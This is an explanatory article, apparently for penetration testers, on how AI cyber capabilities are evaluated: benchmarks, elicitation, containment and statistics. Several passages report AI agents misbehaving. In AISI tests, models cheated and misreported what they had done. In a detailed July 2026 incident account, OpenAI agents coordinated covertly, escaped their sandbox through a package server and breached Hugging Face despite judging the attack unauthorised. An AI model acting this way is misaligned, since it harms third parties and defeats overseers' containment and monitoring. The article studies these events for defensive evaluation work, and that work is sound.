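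Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

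Thesis9 also corrects some news coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months people spent on Zero Energy. Those five months went into designing, building and securing the range, so they don't show how long a human attacker would need to break into it.

### What the flag can't tell you

In cyber testing, a program can check success almost instantly and with little effort, an advantage that is rare in evaluations of dangerous abilities. Nobody has to decide whether a flag is harmful enough or whether an expert would find it useful. Automatic checking lets evaluators repeat a task many times and compare models on equal terms. However, the check depends on the quality of the task and can go wrong in several ways.

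The solution to a puzzle may be in the model's training data, because competitors often publish how they solved it. A model that has read the explanation may remember it instead of working it out. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for this reason, but newer models could have learned from anything published since. ExploitGym has some protection because complete exploits for its flaws aren't widely available. A published human solution shows evaluators that a task is possible, but it also makes the task a worse test for the next model.

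OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, another test of building exploits from known flaws. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. The model scored 39% on these, according to noze. Memorization probably explains some of the gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder, and 20 is a small sample.

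Tasks can also be broken, and a model that fails an impossible task looks less capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given a task made impossible by a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI admits that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

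A model may also take a shortcut when the task works properly. AISI counts going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules as cheating. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model AISI examined tried something of this kind. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

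These figures count attempts, and the automated monitor that AISI used may have missed some. AISI also has people read the transcripts behind its published results, and it doesn't know of any successful cheating in them. Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace these checks, because models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Security testers are well suited to reading transcripts, which requires recognising whether an unexpected route to the flag is a clever attack, an accident of the setup or a breach of the rules. In ordinary penetration testing, an unplanned way in is a good result if it is within the agreed scope, but in an evaluation it may mean that the score measures the wrong skill. Testers therefore have to get used to questioning successful attempts.

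Most tasks also leave out the defenders, so a model loses nothing by trying to log in over and over or scanning every machine it can reach. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. Its results therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. Average success in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, while success in evading detection hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. A test without defenders would miss evasion, which seems to be the models' weaker skill.

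### When the tasks become too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer shows which of them is better. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar at first because many of the first benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

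AISI's short tasks were not saturated, but they didn't show Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the expert-level ones, whereas Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws in ExploitGym, compared with GPT-5.5's 120, and completed The Last Ones three times as often. Different tasks measure different parts of hacking, so a single score can't represent all of them.

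Developers have responded with harder tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic no longer lists Cybench and instead reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, and tests based on OSS-Fuzz (Google's service for finding bugs in open-source software) and the Firefox browser. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, which is a separate skill.

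Harder tests take experts a long time to make, and they may not stay hard for long. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Fresh flaws like the 20 that OpenAI collected are quicker to assemble, but they become public knowledge, so someone has to keep replacing them.

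The expert's role also changes. Someone who writes a library puzzle knows the answer in advance, but Zero Energy's designers had planted no answer and had to work out from the models' records how the attacks worked. This still takes security knowledge, perhaps more of it, because the expert has to follow an attack he didn't think of.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Evaluators can get harder tasks by having the model look for zero-days in real software instead of writing the tasks themselves. At first this happened partly by accident. CyberGym reported 34 zero-days found in the course of the work, along with 18 old patches that hadn't fully fixed the problem. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on its 20 recent V8 flaws, the model found two new ones and used them in an attack.

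OpenAI now treats this ability as a sign of serious danger. Its safety framework puts a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if the model can do either of two things without human help:

- find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many well-protected, real-world critical systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

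OpenAI used experts as well as benchmarks to see whether GPT-6 Astra met this standard. In the experts' tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

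Irregular also judged GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's findings. The two may have used different targets, given the model different amounts of help, or meant different things by "hardened". If a threshold depends on that word, someone with security experience needs to say which defences a target must have.

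The largest search for zero-days is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It gives defenders Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. The project is also a very large, though untidy, test of what the model can do.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

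Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. A flag can't confirm reports like these, so people have to check them. Anthropic describes the work in stages:

1. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, to make sure that it is real.
2. They judge its severity again, without relying on the model's rating.
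3. They check whether somebody has already fixed it.
4. They write a detailed report for the software's maintainers, who design and release a patch.

By May, six security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, or 90.6%, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094, so the model had overrated almost a third of the real flaws. Severity depends on things that the code alone may not show, such as who uses the software and what an attacker could reach through it. Penetration testers are used to judging severity because they have to tell their clients which findings to fix first.

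Checking a model's reports shows how many are wrong, but not how many flaws the model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in Firefox or Linux. So while an evaluator can say that a model handled 84% of the flaws in CyberGym, she can only say that it found a great many with Glasswing. Counts of zero-days also depend on how much software people scan, how much computing time they pay for, and how carefully others have already searched the code.

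The security expert Bruce Schneier is sceptical for other reasons. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its data. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. ExploitGym doesn't settle the argument, since it shows Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws rather than in finding them. Mozilla's figures support Anthropic, but they don't show whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

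Schneier also points out that almost none of the flaws had a patch. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic explains that most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and that some patches come out without an announcement. It also concedes that maintainers can't keep up, and some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, and many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers.

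The backlog remained five months into the project, when the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws, 0.8% of everything Glasswing had found, and calculated that fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer. These low percentages are weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because people had yet to check most of the findings. They do show that the shortage is in the work that follows discovery. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it plans to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

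When a model captures a flag, the evaluator can record the score and move on to the next task. But if the model exploits a previously unknown flaw in a real browser, the evaluator also has to coordinate disclosure with the browser's makers. Security testers already know how to do this, but each finding takes them hours, and a model can produce findings much faster than they can handle them.

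## Getting a model's best performance and containing it during the test

A model that fails the library puzzle may only have run out of commands or lost track of what it had tried. To find out, the evaluator has to change the conditions and run the puzzle again. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance in this way. Evaluators do it because attackers will too, and because a careless setup can make a dangerous model look safe.

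Elicitation also makes the test riskier. A model with better tools, more time and no refusals can do more damage if it gets out of the test network, so the testers also have to contain it.

### What an evaluator can change

The table lists the main ways to raise a model's score. An *agent* here is one copy of a model running in a harness.

| Lever | Example in the library puzzle | Skill it mostly needs |
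|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Advise the model to list every page before attacking any of them | Security, though a model can also improve its own prompts |
| Tools | Install a program that tries thousands of web addresses | Security |
| Harness design | Summarise old output so that the model doesn't lose its place | Machine learning, with security advice on the order of attack |
| Number of attempts | Start the puzzle afresh ten times | Statistics, and security to judge whether a real attacker could start again |
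| Computation per attempt | Allow thousands of commands and longer reasoning | Machine learning |
| Several agents | Have one agent map the site while another tests the login | Both |
| Further training | Train the model on records of puzzles it has solved | Machine learning, with access to the model's training |
| Removing refusals | Use a version that refuses less and switch off the filters | Machine learning, usually with the developer's help |

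Microsoft's February 2026 framework requires "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" when a model gets a full assessment. Evaluators must either fine-tune the model (train it further) on the ability being tested or make sure its prompts and harness bring that ability out. Microsoft's examples include using several agents, optimised prompts and the most helpful tools. Evaluators should also extrapolate from the resources they used to those the relevant attackers would have.

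A team can meet this requirement by prompting the model instead of training it, which suits security testers. They are also used to estimating an attacker's resources, which is part of threat modelling. But the requirement sets no minimum number of attempts or amount of computation, and both can change a result a great deal.

### How much the score moves

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured five of these ways to improve performance on an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. Their main comparison used 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt and up to 20 rounds of commands, the model solved 58% of them. Eight hours of computation on an Nvidia H100 chip, costing less than $36, raised that figure to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

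Having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure worked best. Simply retrying the task and allowing extra rounds also helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent sometimes repeated the same command until its rounds ran out. The researchers also had the model redesign its workflow, which produced some better versions and many erratic ones.

Wei and colleagues trained the model on only 33 successful runs from a separate set of practice puzzles. After five passes over these runs, it did better on the 36 test puzzles. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, so further attempts were less likely to succeed where the first had failed.

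Some of the 40% gain comes from the way Wei and colleagues count successes. The starting figure is for a single attempt, while the improved one counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The usual name for this measure is *pass@k*. If a model makes *n* independent attempts at a puzzle and *c* of them succeed, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed. A model that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%. Published tests use widely different values of *k*. Wei and colleagues list 3 for Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

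Whether attackers get several attempts depends on the target. They can take apart a copy of a program on their own computers as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately. A penetration tester has dealt with both and can say which one a task resembles.

The most recent large study of computation per attempt is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The harness summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and the model was told whether each flag it submitted was correct.

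All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, though the gains may have been small. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling, over which a rise of 0.3 points is enough. On a software engineering benchmark, they describe a gain of about that size as limited. Still, the result shows that even 50 million tokens didn't reveal the models' full ability.

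On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, three of five models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it couldn't get any further and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of a large computing budget, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget year after year will therefore understate progress. They recommend publishing a curve of scores against computation instead of a single score, to show what attackers could do with little money at the low end and ample funding at the high end.

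Setup mistakes can hide even more of a model's ability than a small budget does. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose software stopped reading a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. Fixing this and two related settings raised the score by 85.9 percentage points. On another benchmark, every request to GPT-5.4 failed because the evaluators had set the output limit to five tokens and the service required a limit of at least 16. With the limit at 16, the model scored 81.4%.

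Nobody had made either model better at hacking. An evaluator who knows how language models produce text would see such a low score and suspect a fault, but a penetration tester might reasonably conclude that the model knew nothing about security.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, warns that a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model's ability. It accepts generous budgets for estimating the most a model could do, but objects to comparing those results with scores from a single, limited attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) acknowledges the problem, describing its results as a lower bound that more prompting, further training or longer runs might exceed.

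### Where a penetration tester helps

A penetration tester can probably help elicitation most by reading failed attempts. If an agent spends an hour guessing passwords, the tester can see that it overlooked an unprotected backup file, and can change the tools or the advice in the prompt. If the agent found the file but later lost track of it, the harness may be handling long records badly, and a machine-learning engineer is more likely to know how to fix that.

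Automatic prompt improvement reduces the need for the tester's advice. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the model revised its own instructions without help, which is also why they worry about attackers with little skill. But they deliberately excluded outside knowledge, so their results don't show whether an expert would have written better instructions than the model.

A team drawn from security will find it harder to train the model further or remove its refusals without help. Wei and colleagues could train Qwen because anyone can download it. An outside security firm testing a closed model usually has to use the version the developer supplies, and if that version refuses to attack anything, better hacking tools won't make up for it. A team inside the developer can ask colleagues for a more compliant version, but it still depends on them to make one without damaging the model's other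 abilities.

The studies above don't measure how removing refusals or adding agents changes a cyber score. OpenAI ran hacking tests with reduced refusals in July 2026, and hundreds of its agents began working together without permission.

### How to contain a model that hacks

Keeping a model inside its test is mostly ordinary security engineering. Evaluators run the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its commands can affect. For the library puzzle, the sandbox should be able to reach the library website and nothing else. If it can also reach a service that has internet access, the model might be able to get out through that service.

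The evaluator should also give each run its own password, which opens only what the task requires and expires afterwards. If all the runs share one password, a model that misuses it can affect the other runs, and investigators will struggle to tell which run did what. Logs of the model's commands and network traffic belong on a machine the model can't alter. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to review the alerts.

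These measures matter even when escape isn't the model's goal. An agent that can't solve its task may look for the answer elsewhere, as AISI found when a model whose task was broken tried to get into the institute's testing systems.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the headline of Fortune's same-day article on OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the models did this to cheat on an evaluation.

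OpenAI (2026) was using ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks built on real software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To estimate the models' maximum ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

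According to its technical report, OpenAI had already had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, using a password that OpenAI had given to many of them. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, withdrew the shared password from new work and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

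The next day, agents worked out another way to exchange messages and used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet. They later found login credentials for Hugging Face that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

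Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring linked several suspicious signals. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open model on its own computers.

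OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour for six days at its offices. OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

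Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's review found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. More computation helps evaluators find a model's upper limit, but here it also gave agents that probably couldn't solve their tasks more time to look for a way out.

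OpenAI's first account said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The models had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw, as the published version of ExploitGym does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the models' scores.

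Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the rest. Their judgement is based on transcripts rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that testing agents one at a time can understate what they could do together.

### What the two companies changed

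Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package server from the test environment and restricted access to the research model. High-risk code must now run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it may not reach the internet through another service. OpenAI's tests of the old sandbox had missed the previously unknown flaws that the agents used. OpenAI designed the new setup on the assumption that any single part may fail.

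OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but catching this incident is an easy test because OpenAI had used lessons from it to improve the monitors.

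Evaluators may be able to add some protection without distorting the measurement. A monitor can watch the model without lowering its score, whereas a filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that using the instructions and harness from its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI doesn't report how this affected the models' ExploitGym scores, which an evaluator would need to know before adopting the same setup.

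### A tester's experience of scope

The weaknesses in OpenAI's environment were familiar. A penetration tester asked to break out of it would probably have investigated the shared password and the package server, because testers look for such indirect routes. Security experience is therefore very useful for checking a sandbox before a test.

Penetration testers have much less practice at being responsible for somebody else's attack. A human tester has legal and professional reasons to stay within the agreed scope, and the client can phone and ask them to stop if something goes wrong. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and carried on. Others declined to take part, but an evaluator can't rely on that, so the test environment has to enforce the limits that a contract and a phone call normally would. Malware analysts, who run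 hostile programs in isolation to study them, may be better prepared for this.

An alarm during a hacking test is also easy to dismiss as part of the test, because the test is supposed to produce scans and break-ins. OpenAI's on-call staff may have done this when they let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, though OpenAI doesn't explain their decision. To judge an alarm, the responder has to know which machines the model is allowed to attack in that task, and the people who designed the evaluation are most likely to know.

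## Turning test results into estimates of capability and risk

A penetration tester has to change habits most when interpreting the results. If he tries 30 ways into a client's website and the last one works, he reports the flaw and has done his job, and the 29 failures matter little. In a capability evaluation the failures matter too, because the evaluator wants to know how often the model succeeds. She may even have to argue from 30 failures that a model lacks an ability. A careful penetration tester who finds nothing warns the client that this doesn't prove the system secure, but he rarely has to calculate how strong the evidence of security is.

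### Estimating a success rate

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard formula for pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The paper used it to score the model Codex on programming problems, with 200 attempts at each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Calculating pass@*k* directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − *c/n*)^*k* for *c* successes in *n* attempts, gives estimates that are too low on average. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, it gives a pass@4 of 68%, while the standard formula gives 75%. The bias arises because an observed rate below the true one raises the estimated chance of failing every time by more than an observed rate equally far above the true one lowers it. The standard formula is unbiased, but it only works if *n*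 is at least as large as *k*, so an evaluator with 30 runs can't use it to estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding within 50 attempts.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten (Digital Watch reported two). The 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. If both models had a success rate of about half, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

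### What 30 failures can prove

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with a record of no successes, evaluators usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all *n* attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at most about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it when a drug trial with a sample larger than 30 finds no side effects, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For an AI model, the equivalent is to ask how well the evaluators elicited its abilities.

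Suppose a model has a 5% chance of successfully attacking a particular website on each independent attempt. An evaluation of 30 attempts would record no successes with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. But an attacker who used the model 50 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The evaluator doesn't know that the rate is 5%. She can conclude from 30 failures only that it is probably below about 10%, and at 10% the attacker would almost certainly get in within 50 tries. To show with the same confidence that 50 tries give him at most a 10% chance of getting in, she would need about 1,400 failures in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models that solved the Zero Energy range, cost about $168 a run, so 1,400 runs would cost about $235,000.

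*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes similar calculations for tests of harmful answers. A set of 520 prompts is large enough to detect a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, since the test would almost always produce at least one harmful answer. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 answers, the test would miss it about 95% of the time.

Kaur makes what is probably the best statistical case for skilled testers. If experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, their failure divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much, if the harm rate is 0.1% for a dangerous model and half that for an acceptable one.

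The 90% and 10% are invented, so a real team would have to measure its own figures. To measure the 90%, it could try its methods on a model known to have the ability, a check that Kaur says almost no laboratory reports. This would also expose a broken harness, because the capable model would fail too. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred. This warning applies especially to red teams.

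Published results often omit the information needed for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which developers reported zero or nearly zero successes. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the difficulty. A reader who treats the number of tasks as the number of attempts will get the wrong bound, and a reader given only "0%" can't calculate one.

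### When attempts depend on one another

The 92% in the example holds only if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. If the model can always break into one website in twenty and never into the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but an attacker who tries the same website 50 times does no better than one who tries once. Trying 50 different websites would work much better.

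Evaluators therefore need to vary the tasks as well as repeat them. Kaur gives a standard correction for attempts that come in groups. If each group contains *m* attempts and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, then *n* attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten puzzles. If the correlation between results on the same puzzle is 0.1, the 100 attempts give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, only about as much as 18. The correlation may well be high for hacking puzzles, since a model that misses the idea behind a puzzle tends to miss it on every attempt.

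Learning makes an attacker's later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones. An attacker who reads the record of a failed attempt can give the model better advice for the next one. The model that Wei and colleagues tested did this for itself by rewriting its instructions.

An intruder may also keep his progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks whose steps an agent must complete in order. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs an unbroken run of successes, but if it keeps each completed step, a failure uses up only one attempt. With four steps, a 1% chance of success at each and 50 attempts, the agent has about a one in two million chance of finishing if it restarts after every failure and about a one in 600 chance if it keeps its progress.

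Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed a published test and found that the risk estimate depended heavily on whether failures erased progress. Google's researchers had started a model ten times at each of four steps, and it had failed all 40 times. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated, at 97.5% confidence, that if failures erased all progress, the model could make at least 169 attempts in real use before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, but only 10 if they erased none.

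In a network attack, whether progress survives a failed attempt depends on the defenders. If they notice the intruder, remove his access and change the passwords, he has to start again. If they don't, he keeps control of the laptop he has taken over. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one case, an AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A penetration tester is well placed to say which kind of progress survives a failed attack, though a statistician may have to work out the consequences.

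### Measuring tasks by human working time

A success rate of 60% means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. Evaluators often measure difficulty by how long people take to solve the tasks, as Cybench does. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, turned this measure into a way of comparing models, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains.

The evaluator records how long experts take on each task and how often the model succeeds, and then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

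$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *a* sets the position of the curve and *b* its steepness. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. With *t* in minutes, *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. At 80%, AISI's preferred rate, the same curve gives a horizon of about 24 minutes. Published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

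The horizon measures tasks by the amount of expert work they represent, and the model may finish them much faster. A one-hour horizon also doesn't show that a model works reliably for an hour and then starts to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, but he withdrew the idea after later analyses. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a single curve across many tasks can't separate what happens during a task from differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same tasks can separate these effects.

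*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early application of the time-horizon method to hacking. Using five sets of tasks, Peters found that the best models could solve tasks that take humans six minutes half the time, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. Some of his human times came from competitions and were the fastest team's time, not a typical expert's. A puzzle that takes an ordinary expert an hour counts as a ten-minute task if the fastest team solved it in ten minutes. Peters agreed with a reader that this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software work.

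The security research firm Lyptus Research used ten professional security experts in its study. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens per task, meaning they were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. That horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

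AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 8 months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

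AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without a limit, their success rate doesn't fall far enough to estimate a horizon. The limit keeps the comparison over time fair but understates what a well-funded attacker could do, since models on AISI's ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens. Both figures also predate GPT-6 Astra. The method now needs hacking tasks that take experts days or weeks, and timing people on those is slow and expensive.

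### Trials of novices with and without AI

Time horizons measure a model working alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the model to some people and withhold it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published cyber trial, which the research organisation RAND carried out for AISI.

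Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

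Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that AI gave little help, for much the same reason that 30 failures are weak evidence of inability. An 18-point rise would matter a great deal to defenders if it is real. On the harder attacks, the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is uninformative because it is close to zero divided by zero.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI giving them basic skills, motivation or both. Among participants who finished, novices worked 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither figure was statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their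 safeguards on, which may be less than the models could have given without them.

The people in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot to work on the challenges. Within a month of publication, a RAND follow-up made these findings outdated. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work as an agent on a user's computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

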